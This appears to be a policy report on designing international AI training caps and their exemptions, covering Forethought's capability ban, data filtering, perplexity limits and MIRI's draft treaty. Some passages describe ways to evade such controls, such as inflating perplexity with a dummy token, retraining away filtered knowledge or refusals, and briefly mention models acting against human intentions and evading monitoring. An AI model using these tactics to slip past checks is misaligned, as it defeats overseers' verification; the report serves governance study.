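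Substitutes would end the need for some AI exemptions but not others. Under a critical-use test, a committee would ask the forty hospitals why they couldn't stay under the cap by post-training an existing model on their patient records. In some years the hospitals might answer that such models miss too many rare diseases. Later, as smaller models improve, the hospitals might no longer need the exemption, much as ginger growers stopped needing methyl bromide. Unfortunately, the same improvement would also make the models from every other run below the cap more capable. A company that wants a better model than its rivals have will never find a substitute, because its need depends on what they have. A committee applying a substitutes test would refuse that company, probably rightly, but the company's demand would not fade as the growers' did.

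The Montreal Protocol gave its exceptions a reason to end, but treaties as a whole rarely have one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specifies conditions for ending the entire treaty. If an AI cap also lacks such conditions, anyone waiting for it to be lifted will have a stronger reason to seek an exemption.

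Peaceful nuclear explosions are the closest precedent for general-purpose training. The 1976 treaty on them applied the same limit to peaceful explosions as to weapons tests. A large training run for medicine uses the same chips and similar methods as one for a commercial assistant, and the two may produce nearly the same model until the developer specialises it. A single limit would work for AI training too, but it would give medical projects no extra computation. A model that only predicts protein structures is easier to exempt because an inspector could examine its training data and what it can produce. Even then, someone could reuse the method or the hardware for something else.

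Software differs most from whales and tear gas in that it can be copied. Growers use up methyl bromide, so a smaller allowance each year meant less gas in use, apart from old stocks. A model trained under a one-year permit still works after the permit expires, and if anyone has copied it, there is no quantity like tonnage to track. A treaty can allow less computation for exempt training each year, but it cannot phase out existing models in the same way.

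Australia's sealed reactors suggest a partial answer, since the submarine's crew can use the fuel's energy without having access to the fuel. The hospitals could likewise send questions to a model on guarded computers without holding its parameters, so they couldn't copy or retrain it. Whoever ran the computers could switch the model off when the exemption ended. But a thief who got the parameters out would need only somewhere to store a file, not the shipyard and heavy shielding required to remove a reactor core.

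## Banning only the dangerous capabilities

If governments banned only a handful of AI capabilities and permitted everything else, the agreement would need few exemptions. Makers of cancer-screening software or driverless cars, for example, would not have to apply for one. The main difficulty would be wording the prohibitions, because any dangerous capability they failed to cover would remain legal.

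China proposed a small version of this in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, draft Chinese export controls would forbid the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and would restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. The draft defines these restrictions by capability, regardless of model size. Because they apply to exports, Chinese companies and agencies could presumably keep building and using the same tools at home.

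### Forethought's proposal

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short work-in-progress note from the Oxford research group Forethought, sketches how a ban on named capabilities could work for general-purpose AI. It builds on the idea that society can make itself safer by speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. That idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge in their own paper on it. Earlier plans for an international AI project usually gave the project control of all frontier training. Forethought objects that this would stop the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous.

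Under its plan, the international project would have a monopoly only on training that meets two conditions. The run must exceed a compute threshold, for which the note gives no figure. It must also aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Training that meets only one condition would fall outside the monopoly. The forty hospitals could train a medical model of any size, and a company could work on automated AI research in runs below the threshold.

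Forethought worries most about AI's ability to do AI research, though many lists of dangerous capabilities start with weapons. Once AI can do all the work of improving AI, progress will probably become extremely fast. The world would then have little time between systems that are easy to control and superintelligence that may not be, and a company or country with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one. If people keep doing the research, most other dangers should arrive slowly enough for governments to respond.

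Forethought offers two versions of the rule. In the first, companies need a permit for any training run above the threshold. They get one if the project trusts them, they accept oversight, and they agree not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the second, companies need no permit, but it is illegal to make a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought calls the first version more restrictive and the second riskier. A permit depends partly on what a company is trying to do, while the ban depends on what its system turns out to do. A company could therefore break the ban by accident if its model proved to be a good research engineer, and it would find out only after paying for the training.

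Forethought thinks enforcement looks manageable because training runs above a high threshold are so expensive that only a few companies could attempt them. The project could audit capabilities at intervals during training or place supervisors inside each company, and offenders could go to prison or lose the right to train models. The argument from cost has weakened, however. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. A threshold low enough to cover such models would apply to more companies each year as chips get cheaper.

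The plan also lists capabilities that governments should encourage, which Forethought calls "artificial wisdom". These include forecasting events, analysing policy and helping people reason about ethical questions, such as the moral status of digital minds. They also include finding trades and treaties that benefit both sides, and quickly teaching decision-makers what they need to know. Governments could fund systems with these capabilities through grants and prizes, or build them inside the international project. They could also use advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for access once a system reaches a stated standard.

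Forethought expects industry to prefer a ban on only the dangerous capabilities to a general ban, because companies outside the project could still do advanced research and profit from it. With subsidies and a chance to buy shares in the project, some might be better off than they are now. States outside the project would get many advanced systems without having to build them, so they would have less reason to race and more to lose by breaking the arrangement. Some of the encouraged systems would be worth giving to a rival, since an AI that finds good treaties is more useful if both sides have it.

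The argument about states is plausible for countries that could never reach the frontier. China, however, suspects that American proposals would lock in the American lead, and it might object that the one capability Forethought considers decisive would be reserved for the project. The argument about industry depends on developers being able to build a first-rate coding agent that is a poor AI researcher. AI companies will accept the deal only if they can sell such an agent, because coding is the product they are least likely to give up.

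Forethought acknowledges that the list of forbidden capabilities might miss something dangerous, and that outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one by training it further. It accepts that these problems may prove too hard to solve, but thinks that much more help from AI could justify slightly more danger. Experiments since 2025 give some idea of how hard the problems are.

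### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can keep some kinds of knowledge out of a model by keeping them out of its training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which automatic filters had removed documents relevant to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing on questions about such threats, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

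Anthropic tried a similar filter in the same year on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on general knowledge and coding barely changed.

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported a stronger effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. The method worked better on larger models. On the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of about 7,000. Even that model was small, though, and a frontier model may be able to infer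 some of what the filter removed. Filtering can also rule out legitimate uses, since a model without medical knowledge is of no use to a hospital.

A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses is less useful to a vaccine laboratory. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology collected in a designated set of parameters, which they could then delete. If this works at scale, a developer could train one model, sell the version without the knowledge to everybody and reserve the complete version for licensed laboratories. The parties could then define the licensed exemption by which version a laboratory may use.

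How much of the knowledge can be restored depends on how the developer removed it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found in 2024 that when methods suppress knowledge in a finished model, further training could restore 88 per cent of the lost accuracy. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more robust. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected in other ways. But that is less than a thousandth of the text used in their original training, so the protection would hinder an amateur much more than a government laboratory. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information it is given, so filtering protects less once the model can search the web.

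Specific biological knowledge is one of the better candidates for a targeted ban because it appears in a small share of all text and few other tasks depend on it. An inspector could examine the training data, or at least the filter, before training starts. The treaty would still need an exception for laboratories that require the knowledge, and it would have to limit who may hold a copy of the model that others could retrain.

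### Hacking, coding and AI research

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, tried to separate hacking from programming in a much larger model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the curbs in October 2026 along with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to InternetUA, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The company hoped to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws without making it a worse programmer.

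Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 for a version without the precautions and 33 for the previous model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). So about five-sixths of the improvement over the previous model remained, even though Moonshot had removed the material that taught hacking directly. Most of what remained probably came from better general programming and longer practice at multi-step tasks. The precautions look more effective if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

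Filtering might achieve more than the experiment shows. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in post-training. If so, it started with whatever the base had already learned about hacking. Moonshot published the numbers in a launch announcement, when nobody outside the company could check them. It also promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let anyone train the model further.

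Scores on unrelated tests also tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, compared public language models on standard tests, from general knowledge to programming, and found that a single underlying dimension explained about 80 per cent of the variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and tests on one numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Such a scale would be of little use if a model's strength in mathematics did not help predict its strength in coding.

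This correlation is weaker evidence against separation than it seems. Every large developer has been trying to make its models good at everything, and models that get more computation and better data improve across the board. Under a ban, developers would try to improve some abilities and not others, and today's models don't show how far they would get. Chess programs have played far better than any person for decades without learning to do anything else, but chess has fixed rules and a program can practise against itself without limit. Forethought hopes for similarly narrow excellence in forecasting and policy advice. Those fields have neither advantage, and the best systems in them will probably need broad knowledge and good general reasoning.

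AI research looks like the hardest capability to separate, because it draws on much the same skills as commercial programming. A developer could filter machine learning papers out of the training data, but an AI company could then give the model the company's manuals. Nobody appears to have shown that a frontier model can be excellent at coding but poor at building AI, so a ban on models that can do AI research would probably cover the best coding agents too. Chip design may lie in between, because it relies on specialised languages and on design files that companies keep secret, so a model is less likely to learn it from ordinary text.

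### What would count as automating AI research

Forethought's rule depends on the phrase "meaningfully automate", and a reader of the note asked how anyone could set a clear threshold for it. The phrase could refer to which tasks a system can do, how much it speeds up research, or whether research could continue without people.

Tasks are the easiest to test. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compares AI agents with 61 human experts on seven problems in AI research engineering, such as making training code run faster. With two hours for each problem, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts scored slightly higher. Such tests quickly become too easy. According to an Anthropic text reposted by the Chinese site 53AI, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing published results, and had practically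 solved it fifteen months later. A treaty that set its limit at a score on this test would have needed a new test before most of its parties had ratified it.

The same text divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure and supervising the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and judging what to try next). A rule that let AI do the engineering but not the research could still allow a company to work more than twice as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that engineering takes 60 per cent of the staff's time and research 40 per cent, and that AI makes the engineering ten times as fast. Work that took 100 days would then take 46, with 40 for research and 6 for engineering, provided the company had enough computers for the extra experiments.

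Measuring the speed-up itself avoids this mistake. Anthropic's policy takes this approach, with a threshold of twofold acceleration. But outsiders cannot see the effect in public test scores, as Anthropic's text points out, and nobody can measure it until the model exists and the company's staff are using it. Staff estimates are also unreliable. In early 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer when using them. Today's models are far better, so the figure is out of date, but inspectors could use the same kind of trial inside an AI company.

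If the rule applied only when research could continue without people, it would be clear but would take effect late. A company could do research at several times its earlier pace and still employ someone to approve the experiments. The leading companies already use AI to help build its successors, so a ban on systems that "meaningfully improve" automation also has to define which models count as the baseline, and as of what date.

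Forethought replies that the law can do without an exact definition, as it does with financial fraud. The comparison has some merit. A central rule of US securities law forbids "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" and lets courts decide what qualifies, because swindlers would find the gaps in any list. Most companies know how to stay well away from fraud, even though they rarely know exactly where it begins.

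Vague laws also cause trouble in countries with trusted courts. In 2010, in the case of former Enron head Jeffrey Skilling, the US Supreme Court limited one fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks because a wider reading would have been too vague. The Court could do this because everyone involved had to accept its ruling. The United States and China have no common court that could settle whether a coding model "meaningfully" automates research. States sometimes accept an international court's judgment, as Japan did in the whaling case, but that ruling came nine years after the disputed programme began.

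Fraud law also mostly works after the fact. Victims notice the loss and complain, and a court can order repayment. A company that secretly automates its research has no obvious victim to report it, and a verdict two years later cannot undo what the system has produced. The comparison with fraud therefore fits Forethought's permit version better than its plain ban. An authority dealing with only a few companies could tell each one before a run whether its plan was acceptable, and its decisions would gradually show the others what "meaningfully" meant.

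### A limit on general ability instead

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits need no list of dangerous capabilities. In Constantin's (2026) summary of the essay, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The essay does not specify where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a comment of the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

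The measure, called perplexity, comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). It measures how well the base model predicts text, before reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, learning to predict a very large body of text. If that is right, a measure of prediction covers the source of all the other abilities.

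A model is given the first word of the sentence "The patient has a fever" and has to predict the other four one at a time. If it gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss and which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

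overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexity values that OpenAI published, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity falls only from 2.7 to 2.0 between GPT-3.5 and that range. Nobody can tell beforehand from such a number how dangerous a model will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

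A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on training compute, which permits more capable models every year as methods improve. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text, whatever methods its developer used. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. A developer can also track perplexity during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

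Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's perplexities with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number calculated from many tests. The last column of the table adds a limit of 0.90, chosen only for this example.

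| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | Permitted |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | Permitted |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | Permitted |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If so, a limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 might have permitted most of the progress of those years.

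Kaplan's second objection, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could easily cheat, because changes in training could worsen the number without weakening the model. For example, a developer could make its base model reserve a tenth of all probability for a meaningless symbol. Every correct word would then get nine-tenths of its former probability, which would raise log-perplexity by about 0.105, enough to make a model at 0.80 look like GPT-4. Software that ignored the symbol would restore the original model exactly. An inspector would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

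The third objection is that companies under the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage of training and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's related concern that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train, and might then advance all at once when the limit loosened.

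Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, based on work done at the research group Aether, estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicted each model's capability score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52 per cent of the usual pace (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75), so a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies, especially once a limit has left them no other way to improve.

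The leading companies' record suggests that the effect could be even smaller. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in eleven months and gained 22 points at almost the same perplexity. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, estimates that the frontier has normally advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The invention of reasoning models was an unusual jump, but a treaty has to account for such jumps. Still, halving the pace might be very valuable, and Amodei asks in his essays for little more than an extra year or two.

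### What a general limit would mean for narrow and commercial AI

A perplexity limit would exempt most narrow AI without an explicit exemption. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the limit would not apply to a program that predicts the shapes of proteins or to most of the software in a driverless car. The hospitals' model would be subject to the limit but would probably fall well within it, since their training run is small by frontier standards and OpenAI wants to restrict systems far more capable than people. The hospitals could also specialise a permitted model on patient records, because post-training doesn't count towards the limit.

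The text inspectors use for testing could matter more to the hospitals than the number itself. OpenAI seems to have measured perplexity on computer code. A model that was weak at code but exceptionally good at biology would pass that test, so the choice of text can work as a hidden exemption. Ivanov found that scores on web pages, code and other text moved closely together, which is reassuring for ordinary models but not for one deliberately trained to have uneven abilities. The parties would also need a common test. Kaplan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so a 0.80 from one company can't be compared with a 0.80 from the other.

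The limit would be fairly mild for companies that sell AI, which could keep selling existing models and improving coding agents by reinforcement learning. But a company whose next base model exceeded the limit could not get an exemption by promising to use it only for cancer research, unless the parties added licences. That makes the limit simpler to apply than Forethought's rule, which depends on a project's purpose, but it would also stop some projects that nobody considers dangerous.

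Kaplan would track several measures alongside perplexity. Faisal lists the finished model's capability score, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, all verified by auditors inside the companies. He links these to a proposal by Amodei that a company wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research. That rule would not restrict customers or require separating coding from AI research inside the model, but inspectors would have to monitor how the company's staff used it.

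A limit on the finished model's score would restrict commercial AI more than a perplexity limit would, because every improvement in a coding agent could raise the score. It would also favour specialised models, because a model that is outstanding at a few things and poor at the rest gets a modest score on an index that averages many tests. That would help a company that makes a medical model, but also one that trains a model only to do AI research.

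## Capping all large-scale training and listing the exceptions

An agreement can also forbid all large training runs except those it lists. Its drafters then have to foresee every valuable use rather than every dangerous capability, because anything they leave off the list stays forbidden.

MIRI's draft agreement follows this design. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. An early text appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues published a fuller version in November 2025 and have since revised it. The thresholds are the same in both texts, but the rules for exceeding them have changed a lot.

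### What each size of training run requires

The website's *Article IV* contains the early rules for training. The table compares them with the latest draft.

| Training run | Latest draft | Text on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval | The same |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report beforehand, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Report beforehand; silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless the treaty's agency asks for more time |
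| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden without an exception | The same |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | The same |

Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission, but sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can reach that threshold in roughly a week. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. A lab that trained one model on such a cluster for two weeks would need permission from two governments. The same chips would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the lab could hardly exceed it by accident.

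In the middle tier, a developer must hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the computation the run requires. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. If a consortium of hospitals trained a model in this tier, it would have to let foreign officials look at patient records, although the draft requires a log of who has seen which data and forbids inspectors to take data away.

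Under the early text, a run was approved if the agency missed its deadline. Written approval from both inspectors is now required, so either can stop a run by not signing, and the draft doesn't limit the reasons for refusing. A German carmaker, for example, would need signatures from representatives of the United States and China, which both have carmakers that compete with it.

The website's *Article II* counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total, and the latest draft keeps this rule. This prevents developers from lowering their count by switching to 8-bit numbers, which chips can process about twice as fast.

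### Who can grant an exception

The latest draft lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and anything else its director-general considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give runs in the middle tier a presumption of approval.

These are licensed exceptions with some examples attached. The hospitals could not exceed the cap merely by proving that their model was medical, because the technical body may allow an exception but doesn't have to. The clause also doesn't require an applicant to show that a smaller run or an existing model would be inadequate, whereas growers had to show that they had no substitute for methyl bromide.

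The website text requires a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, for each exception. In the latest draft, the technical body decides instead, and any Council member can veto its decision. The Council's only members at first are the United States and China, so either country can block an exception.

Middle-tier runs now need approval from inspectors who represent the two governments, but nothing in the revised clause obliges those inspectors to respect the technical body's presumption of approval. A company could therefore hold an exception for driverless cars and still wait indefinitely for the inspectors to approve its run.

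Armed forces and intelligence agencies get no exception from the thresholds, which apply equally to civilian organisations such as hospitals. Military and intelligence data centres may, however, receive fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring.

### What happens to models that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. The agreement would let people keep using them. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have published the parameters of many such models, so a ban on using them could not work. Clusters larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to be in declared facilities, and their operators would have to switch them off if inspectors could not rule out forbidden training.

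The draft does restrict changing these models. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, whatever its developer calls it, and may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. If the hospitals used 3 × 10²² FLOP to specialise an existing model on their patient data, they would need the inspectors' approval, but they could use over three times as much data before reaching the limit.

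The limit applies to each run, and the definitions don't specify whether successive runs count together. A developer could request 9 × 10²² FLOP in spring and the same amount in autumn. The inspectors could refuse the second request, but it would be simpler to apply the limit to all the post-training a model has received.

Letting everyone use existing models made more sense in 2025 than it does now. Scher and colleagues wrote that it did not seem obvious that using the models of August 2025 could speed up the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive inspections. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has since begun to speed up AI research considerably. A company could therefore use its best existing model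 to develop better training methods, and only the agreement's rules on research would prevent this.

The exemption also encourages companies to hurry their largest runs while governments negotiate. If a ban on larger runs may last for decades, a model completed the week before it starts could stay the best legal model for years, and new competitors could not catch up by training one of the same size. Drafters can reduce this incentive by setting a cut-off date that falls before the negotiations become public, but developers would then object that the rule punishes them for something that was lawful at the time.

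### Research that the agreement would control or ban

Because better methods would otherwise erode the cap, Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs
- training methods that spread the work over many sites, or otherwise help developers avoid the thresholds
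- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body classifies restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers may carry out controlled research if their government monitors it and makes it available for review. Nobody may carry out prohibited research, and the parties may not fund, teach or publish it.

The latest draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The earlier *Article VIII* on the website does not include this permission. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to frontier training methods that makes AI more efficient to develop or use. Under that text, a hospital engineer who found a way to retrain a large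 model to run more cheaply might have needed official clearance.

The permission for applied research is welcome, but it depends on predicting where the research will lead. A 2017 paper by Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation between English and German or French. An official reviewing the proposal would probably have classed it as applied research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

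Article IX partly addresses the problem of accidental discoveries by requiring each government to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing them. But a researcher would have to recognise the discovery and then give up publishing it. The approved list of techniques also helps, because nobody could lawfully use a new method in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had added it to the list. That would delay harmless improvements too, such as a better way to train models on medical scans.

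### Three training runs under the draft

The rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token is enough to place most projects in a tier. Two of the three examples below are invented. The third, ESM3, is a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | FLOP | Under the latest draft | Narrow in fact? |
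|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Report and approval | Yes, if it learns only from driving |
| Medical language model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Needs an exception | No |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Needs an exception | Yes, but it can design proteins |

A driving model trained from scratch on only video and the movements of the steering wheel and pedals is about as narrow as a large model can be, and it can't write a program or explain a virus. But some developers now start from a general model, because it has already learned what a school bus or a flooded road is. In 2024, for example, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, a driving model they had built on Google's Gemini.

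Whether the company's training is legal depends on whether it starts from an existing model. If the company trains its model from scratch, 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP is well under the cap. If it uses the same amount of compute to further train a language model from before the agreement, that counts as post-training and exceeds the limit of 10²³ FLOP. The company could then comply by cutting its data from 2 trillion tokens to about 1.6 trillion. The distinction is sensible because the second car contains a general-purpose model, but the company's engineers might not expect it.

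The medical language model is over six times the cap and as large as a version of Meta's Llama 3, a general model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters that was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. There isn't nearly enough medical text for a training run of that size. When researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and their partners built a medical model called Meditron in 2023, they collected about 48 billion tokens of medical papers and guidelines, a third of one per cent of 15 trillion. Patient records would add more, but most of the training text would still have nothing to do with medicine. The result would be a general model that was unusually good at medicine, and an exception for it would let its owner build something close to a commercial assistant.

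Meditron's training would also fit within the draft's limits. Its developers started with an existing model, Llama 2, and trained it further. Training 70 billion parameters on 48 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the draft's limit on post-training. A medical developer could further train a model of this size on nearly five times as much text without needing an exception.

ESM3 exceeds the cap by 7 per cent, but an honest applicant could mistakenly report a figure below it. EvolutionaryScale's data contained 771 billion distinct tokens, and by the rule of thumb, training on each of them once would take only 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the cap. The model went through its data more than twice on average, though, and each pass takes as much compute as the first. If applicants reported only the size of the dataset, ESM3 would be placed in the middle tier. They have to report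 the total number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats.

ESM3 is narrow in the sense that matters most to MIRI, because a protein model is not going to take over AI research. The technical body could reasonably grant it an exception for drug discovery, but a treaty aimed at biological weapons might refuse one. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and certain toxins before training the small version of ESM3 that it released openly. Exempting all narrow AI because it seems harmless would therefore exempt one of the few kinds of AI that governments have singled out as dangerous.

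### What "narrow" means in law

No international agreement defines narrow AI, and MIRI's draft doesn't either. The draft adapts its definition of AI from an American bill on whistleblowers, and its commentary acknowledges that this definition may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. The exceptions depend on the phrases "application-specific" and "general cognitive capabilities", which the draft does not define.

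The EU's AI Act instead defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. The last condition is useful in drafting an exemption because it means a model's classification doesn't depend on how the product is labelled.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a more practical test. As a rule, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model that meets both conditions is still excluded if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. All three models in the table exceed the compute threshold. The medical model counts as general-purpose because it generates language and can use it for many tasks. ESM3 and a driving model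 trained from scratch would normally be excluded because they don't generate language, or images or video from text.

The EU AI Act has a workable test for classifying models, but it was written for a milder purpose. A company that misclassifies its model under the Act faces paperwork and perhaps a fine. Under a cap, the classification would decide whether the company could train the model at all, so many more companies would try to fit their models into the exceptions. For example, a developer could train a large general model and teach it to refuse every question that isn't about medicine. Anyone with the model's parameters might undo that with a little more training, so the test would have to cover what the model can do after an attempt to retrain it, as well as how it behaves when delivered.

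Inspectors could also look at the training data before the run, while a refusal can still prevent it. If 99 per cent of the text has nothing to do with the declared task, the applicant should have to explain why. This would not settle every case, since even a medical model needs ordinary language, but it would save the technical body from arguing about the meaning of a word.

### How other proposals treat exceptions

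Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an earlier version of the cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Their treaty would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Its other main provisions cover emergency plans, whistleblowers, communication channels and talks on an enforcement agency, with no list of exempt purposes. Leaving out exemptions was easier to defend in 2023, when few projects outside the leading AI companies came near a plausible limit. Without exemptions, no one can stretch the definition of "medical" to avoid the cap, but hospitals must either use a smaller model or campaign to raise the cap for everyone.

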